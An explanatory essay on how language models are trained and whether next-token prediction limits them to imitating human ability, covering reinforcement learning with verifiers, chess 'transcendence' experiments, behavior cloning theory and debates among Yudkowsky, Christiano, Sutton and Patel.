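# Whether language models only imitate, and what variable computation time adds

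## How a language model is trained and how it produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents that write software. The models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and researchers disagree about whether they can do more than imitate it. Some argue that a program that learns to predict human text can only copy the people who wrote it. Others answer that a model that can spend more computation on a harder problem does something that copying doesn't explain. Both arguments depend on how models are trained and how they produce answers.

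### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. "Morning" is usually a single token, while a rarer word may split into two or three. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, often of between 100,000 and 250,000 tokens.

In next-token prediction, a training program runs the model over an existing text and, at each position, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It turns that probability into a penalty, the loss:

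loss = −log P(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

The bar reads "given", and the logarithm is the natural one. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. As the probability falls towards 0 the loss grows without limit, so a model pays heavily for ruling out what then appears. Take the text "Good morning everyone", with each word as one token and some invented probabilities:

| Token | Text before it | Probability from the model | Loss |
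|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (start of text) | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| morning | Good | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| everyone | Good morning | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The three losses add up to 6.91, an average of 2.30 per token. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.001, the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and the negative logarithm of 0.001 is also 6.91. Adding the losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and taking the negative logarithm of the result. This is why *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) can write the aim of this training as maximizing the sum of the log-probabilities, which is the total loss with its sign reversed.

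The training program then calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's parameters would reduce the loss, and moves each one slightly in that direction. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a large model has many billions of them. The probability of "everyone" after "Good morning" might rise from 0.10 to 0.11, while the other candidates' probabilities fall slightly because all the probabilities must sum to 1. Training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

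The loss never reaches zero on real text because people do not always write the same thing after the same words. If writers follow "Good morning" with "everyone" one time in ten, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving "everyone" a probability of 0.1. The ideal predictor therefore matches the frequencies in the text. The loss does not measure whether the text is true or whether its writer was good at the subject.

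Researchers often report the average loss as perplexity, which is e raised to that average. In the example, e^2.30 is about 10, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1. Perplexity per token depends on the text and on how the vocabulary splits it into tokens, so two models' figures are comparable only if both the text and the split are the same.

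### From probabilities to an answer

One run of the network is called a forward pass. The network converts each input token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes in information from the positions before it and then transforms the result. After the last layer, the network scores every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities for a single next token.

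A program produces an answer one token at a time. It usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) describe this loop formally in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. The loop continues until the model produces a special "stop" token or the text fills the context window, the longest input the model can take. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should give the same answer every time. At higher settings, two runs may differ at a single token, and all the text after it can then differ too, because each token depends on the earlier ones. In the ordinary loop the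 model cannot delete a token, so it can correct a mistake only by writing a correction after it.

Each forward pass goes through the same layers, whatever the next token is. A common rule of thumb is that a pass takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. Processing the earlier text takes more computation as that text gets longer, so a token late in a long answer takes somewhat more than an early one. But the amount of computation does not depend on how difficult the token is to work out. A standard model uses one pass to produce "America" after "The United States of", and one pass of nearly the same size to produce "7" after "Dividing 48,917 by 73 leaves a remainder of". A person would fill in the country without thinking but would work out the remainder on paper.

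The number of passes can grow with the length of the response. A response of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 passes, and some of those tokens can be working that the model writes before its final answer.

### The stages of training

Developers train a current model in several stages, each with a different standard for good performance. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives the usual order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and then reinforcement learning.

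Pretraining, by far the largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of web pages, books and computer code. Nearly all of this text is human in origin, though some developers now mix in text from other models. When given a question, the resulting base model may continue with an answer or with four more questions of the same kind, as on an exam sheet, because both are plausible continuations. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, calls this condition "knowledge without behavior".

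Many developers now follow pretraining with an extra stage called mid-training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it typically covers 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected material, heavy on mathematics, science and code, and lengthens the context window to between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. The loss is the same as in pretraining, and the target is still text. Developers choose the material partly because it contains examples of habits useful for later training, such as checking a result, abandoning a failed approach or breaking a problem into parts.

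Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller set of chosen examples, each a question with a good answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a version in which only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce an answer given a question. The target is still text, either worked solutions or example conversations, written by people or by other language models.

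Chatbot makers often add preference tuning, which trains the model to give answers that human judges rate higher, or that a smaller model predicts they would. The target is human taste, rather than a text to reproduce or a fact to check. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers who work on reasoning and agents often skip this stage.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the developer supplies problems and a verifier instead of target text. A verifier is any procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a comparison with the known result of a sum, a test suite for a piece of code, or a proof checker. The model produces several attempts at each problem by ordinary sampling, the verifier checks them, and the training program makes the successful attempts more probable. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training one of the company's models with 16 attempts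 at each problem, on tasks ranging from mathematics to software engineering and web search. Each attempt could be up to 48,000 tokens long at first and up to 64,000 later.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. They score 1 and the others score 0, for an average of 0.25. In the widely used method GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training program compares each attempt's score with that average. It raises the probability of the tokens in the 4 attempts that scored above average and lowers the probability of the tokens in the 12 that scored below. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

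In this stage, then, the model is trained to produce results that pass a check. In the simplest form of the method, the verifier checks only the final answer, and the tokens before it can be anything that works. People still write many of the problems and most of the checks, but they don't have to supply solutions for the model to match. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that finishes its training this way, gives a practical reason for preferring such checks to human ratings. Every problem in the model's training set has an unambiguous test that a program can run, so the developers did not need a second model to estimate quality, which would have introduced errors.

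The Mellum developers ran this stage twice to make two separate models. One answers more or less directly. The other, the "Thinking" version, started from a separate set of examples and trained on harder problems, including long mathematical ones. Models of this second kind write a chain of thought before they answer. In this text, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the model works through the problem, tries an approach, tests it and perhaps drops it. Training is over by the time the model is answering questions, so its parameters no longer change and there is no target of either sort. The chain of thought only adds more forward passes. In an agent, a program around the model also carries out commands that appear in the model's output, such as running code or searching the web, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next.

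### Distillation and pass@k

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Developers commonly collect solutions from a strong model, often with chains of thought, and use them for supervised fine-tuning of a weaker or smaller one. The training loss is the same as in ordinary next-token prediction, but no person wrote the target text, and if the stronger model went through reinforcement learning, a verifier's checks helped shape that text. In the many models that learn from other models, it is therefore harder to separate the influence of human text from that of checked results.

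Because sampling involves chance, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers describe this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. For a whole benchmark, researchers average over the problems, and two models with the same average at k = 1 can differ widely at larger k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k. One that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but a pass@10 of just over 99.9%.

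Real models fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by a nonprofit that tests AI agents, includes figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few more attempts would probably make much difference only on the tasks with mixed results. A high pass@k is also of little use without a way to tell which of the k answers is right, such as a verifier.

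### Leading models in late 2026

The leading models now reason at length and work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR measures this ability with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In results METR published in November 2026 on a new suite of much longer tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), and that length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is rough.

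*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the same model's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes without a written chain of thought. That estimate comes from a different set of tasks, on which the model was already close to the top score, so the ratio of the two horizons would not reliably measure what the written reasoning adds.

Much of the work still needs people. OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the report, someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents completed an estimated 35% of tasks of that length without human help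 by October, up from 13% in March.

Results are weaker where no program can check the work. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

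## What it means to call a language model an imitator

Someone who says that a language model "only imitates" may be making any of five claims:

- Objective: training rewards the model for matching what people wrote.
- Outputs: the model's text resembles text that people write.
- Process: the network arrives at its text by the steps a person would take.
- Source: the model learned everything it can do from human examples.
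- Ceiling: the model cannot do better than the people it learned from.

The objective claim is true of pretraining and false of reinforcement learning with a verifier. The ceiling claim matters most to anyone who wants to know what these systems will be able to do. None of the five claims follows from the one above it, though people often infer the ceiling claim from the objective claim, on the grounds that a program that learned to copy us can't be better than us.

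### How the claims come apart

Calling a language model an imitator can mean that its training objective is to match human text, or that its outputs resemble human text. At the very start of training, only the first is true, because the network already has that objective but produces gibberish.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a case where a model produces human-looking output by a process that no person uses. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will end, which a typist would do by glancing at the margin. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents its position along the line as a point on a coiled curve in six dimensions. It compares that position with the expected line length by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. The essay likens this to evolution, which shaped human brains for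 survival and reproduction, even though people don't think about reproduction when they do a sum. In the same way, a model's training objective can explain why a mechanism exists without showing what the mechanism is. Predicting line breaks is a small task, though, and the same network may do arithmetic or argue a case in a much more human way.

A model can also use the same process as people without having learned it from them. Similarly, a child who has never seen long division might invent it out of subtraction and counting. The steps would match the schoolbook's, but the child wouldn't have learned them from an example.

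A chess model trained only on human games can play better than the people who played them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict the next character in transcripts of human games on Lichess. The transcripts contained moves and results, but no picture of the board or statement of the rules. For each network, the researchers kept only games by players rated at or below a cap. The networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A third network, with a cap of 1500, did not surpass its sources, and the researchers link this to a lack of diversity in its training games.

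Zhang and colleagues also proved that exact copying could not have produced the improvement. Take k players who are equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A perfect predictor gives each move the average of the probabilities with which the players would choose it. If a program samples from those probabilities unchanged, the copy's expected score is also an average:

score of the copy = (score of player 1 + … + score of player k) / k

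An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the copy never beats the best player.

Lowering the temperature changes this. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise blunders, but no single blunder has a probability above 10%. The exact copy also finds the best move 40% of the time. At temperature zero it finds the best move every time, because that move is the most probable. This is like letting the players vote, with their scattered blunders each getting too few votes to win. If one blunder were more common than the best move, the copy would make that blunder every time at temperature zero.

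A rating of 1500 is still a little below the chess program Stockfish's rating on the weakest setting the researchers used. The experiment refutes the claim that a model's sources always set a ceiling on its ability, but it doesn't show that a model can get far above them.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform the sources it learned from, one of which is voting. They invented a large set of fictional facts, simulated experts who each believed some of them and got the rest wrong, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero.

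A model can also benefit from experts writing mostly about what they know. If lawyers write nearly all the text about law and doctors nearly all the text about medicine, an exact copy gets both subjects right and beats every individual, even without a low temperature. The proof about chess players doesn't apply, because it assumed that everyone contributes equally to every question. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues give a condition that must hold for this to work:

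average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here r is how well an expert does on a question, and g is the expert's share of the text on that question. Experts who write more about a question must tend to be better at it.

The remaining way for a model to outperform the experts it imitates is to combine their knowledge. If one expert knows which town a person was born in and another knows which country that town is in, the model can name the person's country of birth, which neither expert could do alone.

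A defender of the ceiling claim can instead make the weaker claim that a model can't exceed what its sources know collectively. Voting and specialization are compatible with that. Combining facts is harder to classify, because the answer followed from facts in the text but didn't appear there.

### Behavior cloning

In robotics the objective claim has an exact form. Imitation learning is the problem of learning to act from recordings of someone else acting, and its simplest method is behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it in terms of policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. A demonstrator performs a task n times, each time for H steps, and the recordings give the situation x and the action a at every step. From a set of candidate policies, the method then selects the policy π that disagrees with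 the demonstrator least often:

minimize, over π: Σᵢ (1/H) Σₕ 1[π(xᵢₕ) ≠ aᵢₕ]

The index i runs over the n recordings and h over the H steps. The bracket is 1 where the policy's action differs from the recorded one and 0 where they agree. If the demonstrator doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation, researchers usually replace the bracket with the log loss, −log π(a | x). The learner gets no information about whether the actions were good. Researchers call the demonstrator an "expert", but the definition doesn't require skill.

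*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains that next-token prediction is a special case of behavior cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's result is that the token is added to the end of the text. With those substitutions, the log loss for behavior cloning becomes the pretraining loss, term by term, so a base model is a behavior clone in the technical sense.

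A language model differs in two ways from an imitator such as a self-driving car that learns from a human driver. The car usually learns from one demonstrator or a few similar ones, while the model learns from millions of writers who disagree with each other and rarely identify themselves. Those writers also had information that isn't in the text. For example, someone who reports an experiment watched it happen, but the model has to predict the result from only the words that came before it.

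Behavior cloning is also known to let mistakes compound. The recordings cover only situations that the demonstrator got into, so a clone that makes a small mistake may end up in a situation they don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. A car driven by a clone can drift off the road this way. In the older analysis, the clone's total shortfall relative to the demonstrator could grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues showed that when the clone is trained with log loss, the shortfall need not grow with length, provided that one of the candidate policies matches the demonstrator exactly and the total score for a run stays within a fixed range.

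No real network can match everyone who writes on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues found that when no available network matches exactly, the trained network's error can exceed the best available network's by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. In the worst case, this happens with every training objective that adds up losses token by token. A model trained only to imitate can therefore still write long passages that no person would.

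This theory measures a clone by how far it falls short of the demonstrator, so matching the demonstrator looks like the most a clone can achieve. This probably explains some of the appeal of the ceiling claim.

### Predictors, imitators and simulators

A language model's direct output is a list of probabilities for what comes next, so it is a predictor. It becomes an imitator when a program samples from those probabilities and prints the result. The short essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting is harder than imitating, because a predictor is scored on the exact words a particular person wrote, while an imitator can write anything that would pass for human.

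Yudkowsky contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network's samples only need to be plausible. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, replied in the comments that this comparison is shaky. If the first network has to continue a given text so that the result looks human, its task is even harder than prediction. So whether imitation is easier than prediction depends on how strictly the output is judged and how much freedom the imitator has.

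The pseudonymous writer janus proposed a third word, simulator, in 2022. On this view, the network is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like objects that obey those laws. A prompt sets up a situation, and each new token moves it forward one step. The network can continue a conversation between an astronomer and a flat-earther, and it would be odd to ask which of them expresses the network's own opinion. The distinction matters for testing, because a prompt that looks like a weak pupil's homework makes wrong answers more likely. A tester who uses such a prompt may learn about the pupil in the text but little about what the network can do.

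The word "simulator" misleadingly suggests a network that first identifies the writer and then runs a copy of the writer's mind. Yudkowsky thinks this is backwards, because identifying the writer exactly can be harder than anything the writer does. Christiano agreed that "simulator" is probably a poor description of what happens inside the network. "Predictor" has a similar problem. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title describes the trained model. All three words are useful for talking about training or use, but none of them settles the process claim.

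### Cases where prediction is harder than writing

In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text can require greater-than-human intelligence. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The person who made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes.

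A model that can factor would have a lower loss on the list than one that can't. There are 21 two-digit primes. A model that knew only that one of them came next, and gave each the same probability, would have a loss of −log(1/21), or about 3.04, on that entry. If the list always gives the smaller prime first, a model that could factor would have a loss near zero. Multiplying primes hundreds of digits long is still quick, but nobody has published a way to recover them from their product in any practical amount of time. A model that could recover them would still have a lower loss.

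Hashes are another example. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and is designed to be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can produce a page of hashes, each followed by the text it came from, but a model would have to reverse the function to predict the text from the hash.

Both cases work because the writer did not produce things in the order they appear on the page. Tom Shlomi, another commenter on the essay, applied this to chess. If the game transcripts named the winner before the moves, a user could begin by stating that White wins, and a good enough predictor might then play White better than any human in the data.

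Other text, such as a news report or the results section of a scientific paper, records events that the writer doesn't control. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of games between two copies of the chess engine Stockfish. A person may have posted the games online, but a model can predict the moves well only if it learns to play chess at Stockfish's level. The post suggests thinking of the internet as written by the whole universe, with people as the part that touches the keyboard. It also notes that a given network may be unable to learn to play that well.

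In Yudkowsky's remaining case, an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes can perform those mistakes without being prone to them herself. Training similarly rewards a model for predicting a writer's errors, and a model can do this well without being as error-prone as the writer.

These cases show that the objective has no ceiling at human level. A model that predicted text as well as the cleverest person alive could still lower its loss by predicting better. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, stressed in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that whether training will produce such a model is a separate question.

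Kulveit accepted that the difficulty of predicting text has no upper limit but objected to the claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human". Human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard. On Kulveit's account, people and language models differ in the data they predict and the limits they work under. A network has a fixed number of parameters and a limited amount of computation, and training will tend to use them where they reduce the loss most, which is not in breaking hash functions. People would also benefit from predicting lottery numbers, but we learn very little about people from knowing this.

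The same reasoning changes the case of the actress. Suppose a pupil forgets to carry and writes 27 + 35 = 52. The way to predict this answer with the least computation is often to add the columns without carrying, as the pupil did. Purely random slips can't be predicted with any reasonable amount of computation. So a network with limited resources may repeat human steps, and the process claim could be true of it even though the objective sets no upper limit on its ability.

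Christiano illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random, so that win rate is not impressive. We can learn little about a player who is far from perfect from how hard it is to do the task perfectly.

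Kulveit and Christiano are right about this, but their objections don't refute Yudkowsky's answer to the ceiling argument. The reviewer who criticized the essay's title added that the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, since developers had stopped training on human text alone. That is a fair description of the leading models, but the question still matters for judging how much of their ability could have come from pretraining.

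### In order to predict, or via predicting

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or by making such predictions. We can't tell which from the loss function.

A language model can multiply 17 by 24 in two ways. If it puts 408 straight after the equals sign, it has worked out the product inside the network in order to predict the next token. It can instead write out the steps as a person would: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the total is 408. It then reaches the answer by predicting human working, and the answer is right for the same reason the person's would be. One model can do both, so the question is which method accounts for more of its ability.

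Christiano proposed a test in which a model forecasts the outcome of a news story in two ways. It first predicts the outcome directly. It then predicts the text of someone reasoning step by step about what will happen next, and the outcome that person reaches is the second forecast. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability depends on having learned to copy useful steps of human reasoning.

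Christiano expected direct prediction to work better in some ways, because a model picks up much unspoken knowledge about how news stories go, and step-by-step prediction to work better in others. Christiano thought copying human steps was the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work. A model that predicted almost perfectly would think in order to predict, and writing out the steps would add only a little computation. But Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models got that far, so experiments are needed to find out which method works better.

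Writing out the steps also takes many more forward passes, so a better forecast in this test could come from the content of the human steps, from the extra computation, or from both. The large gap between GPT-6 Astra's time horizons with and without written reasoning could have the same explanations. A model trained with reinforcement learning may also write steps that tended to pass a check, whether or not a person would have written them. Such a model could depend entirely on its written steps without reaching its answers by predicting what a person would write.

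### The five claims applied to four cases

In the table, the pupil learned long division from a teacher and now gets marks for correct answers. The chess model, one of the networks Zhang and colleagues trained, plays at low temperature. The reasoning model went through pretraining and then reinforcement learning with a verifier.

| Claim | Parrot repeating a phrase | Pupil doing long division | Chess model trained on human games | Reasoning model with a verifier |
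|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: match what people do | Yes, loosely: the bird matches a sound | At first; later the marks depend on the answer | Yes | Yes in pretraining; no once a verifier does the scoring |
| Outputs: resemble people's | Yes, in sound | Yes | Yes, with fewer blunders | Often, though the verifier doesn't require it |
| Process: the steps a person takes | No: a speaker chooses words for their meaning | Yes | Unknown; it has no board to look at | Unclear: written steps can look human while the network works differently |
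| Source: learned from human examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; how much is in dispute |
| Ceiling: cannot beat its sources | Yes: the phrase says no more than its owner did | No: a careful pupil can make fewer slips than the teacher | No for rating caps of 1000 and 1300; no gain at 1500 | The objective sets none: a verifier passes any answer that meets its test |

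## The argument that predicting text can only yield imitation

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether human performance is a ceiling for AI systems that learn by imitating people, and found little discussion of the point in the technical literature. Many people think the answer is plainly yes. Their reasoning, written out, has four premises and a conclusion:

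1. Training rewards a language model for agreeing with text that people wrote.
2. The best model that such training can produce reproduces the distribution of human text. It gives every continuation the probability with which people would write it.
3. That distribution contains only what people can do.
4. Nothing that happens after training adds to it.
5. Therefore the model can't do more than people can.

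The conclusion follows from the premises as long as "people" means the same thing throughout. It could mean a typical writer, the best specialist in each field, or everyone who has ever written, taken together. The last reading makes the argument much weaker, because a model that can't outdo all writers combined could still outdo every individual expert.

### Parrots and meaning

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave this view its most famous name in the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means random. In their account, a language model strings pieces of language together according to how they combine in its training text, without reference to what they mean. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent sentences coming from a person with something to say. Much of the paper concerns the costs of very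 large models and the prejudices in web text, and it isn't mainly about how capable a model could become.

The parrot comparison implies a ceiling on ability only if we also assume that a system with no grasp of meaning can't do better than the text it learned from. The chess networks that Zhang and colleagues trained count against this assumption, since two of the three outplayed their sources without ever seeing a board. When Zhang and colleagues mapped one network's internal states, positions that White had already won were separated from positions that Black had won. This shows only that the internal states contain information about who has won. Someone could reasonably refuse to call that understanding, but two of the networks still played better than their sources.

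Abreu and colleagues cite the parrots paper for a different claim, that pooled text tends to amplify biases its writers share. The arithmetic of voting, covered later, supports this warning well.

### Coffee cups and blickets

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, rely mainly on premise 3. They are psychologists who regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or a library catalogue. Such technologies pass on what people have already found out. Finding out something new requires contact with the world, and they doubt that a record of other people's discoveries can teach anyone to make their own.

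In one test by Yiu and colleagues, which they call the innovation task, the usual tool for a job is missing. For instance, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and can choose between a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The pot would keep the heat off the hand, although it looks nothing like a sleeve. The lid goes with coffee but wouldn't help. The imitation task uses the same objects but asks which of them goes best with a sleeve, and the right answer is the lid.

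Forty-two children aged three to seven scored 88.4% on the imitation task and 30 adults scored 84.9%, where guessing would give about 33%. On the innovation task, the children scored 85.2% and the adults 95.7%. The five language models in the later version of the study scored between 59% and 83% on imitation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*. The models did much worse on innovation than either group of people, and tended to choose the coffee lid again.

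The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine on a screen that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough and sometimes it takes a combination, so a player has to work out both which blocks matter and what kind of rule applies. The machine and the word "blicket" are invented, so it is hard to solve the problem by relying on things one has read. Four-year-olds who could play freely with the machine worked it out. When the researchers described the children's trials in words to several language models, including ones from OpenAI and Google, the models struggled to identify the blickets.

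Yiu and colleagues also report that deep reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error, struggled with the blicket problem. So learning from text can't fully explain the failure. Perhaps young children are much better than any of these systems at learning a rule from a few examples.

The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and none had gone through reinforcement learning with a verifier or wrote a long chain of thought before choosing. Their scores are weak evidence about a model of late 2026. Anyone repeating the tool test would need new problems, since some of the original ones have been published with their answers. The subtitle of the journal version, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, ends with "Cannot (Yet)", so the researchers themselves allowed that this might change.

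The tests also can't establish a limit on what models can learn to do. Yiu and colleagues propose that if a model trained on text has some ability, that suggests people could acquire it by imitation, and if it doesn't, the ability may require innovation. This is a sensible way to study children, but by this reasoning a model that chose the plant pot would only show that imitation can teach tool use.

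### Predicting people and predicting the world

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has a more radical objection. In September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, which is no substitute for knowing the consequences of an action: "They don't have the ability to predict what will happen." In his view, a model also has no goal, so nothing makes one of its possible statements the right one, and it doesn't learn from an unexpected reply.

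The distinction isn't entirely clean, because some text, such as the results section of a paper, records what happened. But pretraining doesn't show the model the consequences of its own choices. A news report continues the same way whether the model gave its next sentence a high or low probability. Sutton made this point when Patel, a podcaster, suggested that predicting the next token was the model's goal. Sutton argued that it isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

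Patel then brought up mathematics, where models had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics differs from the physical world, which has to be learned from experience. In mathematics, he said, working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation, similar to planning, and a model can have the goal of finding a proof. This is a large concession, because the argument from imitation was supposed to apply to everything a language model does.

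Sutton repeated it the following year, after founding a company with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton explained that in games and mathematics we know exactly what each move does. The proof checker Lean, for example, takes a proof from one state to the next. But Sutton has not seen a system that learns for itself how its world works and then plans with what it has learned.

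By then Sutton's main complaint was about premise 4. A model's parameters don't change while people are using it, so it can't learn from anything that happens during that use. Javed accepted any amount of training beforehand but objected to stopping afterwards. They thought text written by models wouldn't solve the problem either, because people still have to decide which of it is good. Javed asked who would produce such data if all the engineers at the AI companies went on vacation.

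Their point about learning seems right to me in one respect and too strong in another.

Fixed parameters limit what a model can keep from one task to the next, but they don't determine what it can work out within a single task. The network inside the chess engine Stockfish also stays fixed during a game, yet by searching through possible continuations, the engine finds strong moves in positions that have never occurred before.

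### Patel's reply

Patel answered at more length in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, published in October 2025. Its central claim is that imitation and reinforcement learning are not different in kind. Predicting a token is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long, in which the model guesses and gets a reward based on how good the guess was.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 when it samples the token that the person wrote, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then p, the probability it gives to that token. Raising p increases the reward and reduces the prediction loss, −log p, so for a single token, training on reward and training on prediction both raise p. Over many texts, they lead to different probabilities. If 60% of writers continue a sentence one way and 40% another, the lowest average loss comes from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the highest average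 reward comes from always choosing the more common continuation.

In both cases, however, the model is rewarded for agreeing with a person. Patel accepts this, and thinks the more useful question is whether imitation helps a model learn from real results later. The reply is convincing on this point, because a network with random parameters would fail every attempt at an olympiad problem and so learn nothing from the verifier. Imitation gets a model to the point where some attempts succeed.

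Patel's best example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It learned first from human games and then from results, and became better than any human player, so starting with human data did not limit it to human level. Its successor AlphaZero used no human games and was stronger still, so Sutton may be right that human data is dispensable in the end. Patel also borrows a comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

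Patel concedes several points to Sutton, including that current models need an enormous amount of data and don't learn continually. A run of reinforcement learning may produce tens of thousands of tokens and end with only a pass or a fail, which is far less information than an animal gets by looking around.

### Copying a stronger model

Models trained to imitate other models provide some evidence of what imitation transfers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

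Tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving gave a different picture. Across the benchmarks the researchers used, broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model, and sometimes made it worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
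|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered a second time, it used a list again 83% of the time. One copy's explanation of a machine learning method was confident and neatly organized but entirely wrong.

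The last column of the table suggests that imitation can transfer more than style. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers of the same type as the test, and training on them closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT. Snell, who worked on the study, returns to it in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (2026) and adds experiments on mathematics problems and exam questions. Fine-tuning on a specific task brought out ability in models that were otherwise too weak to show any, and with more examples, even weaker models showed some.

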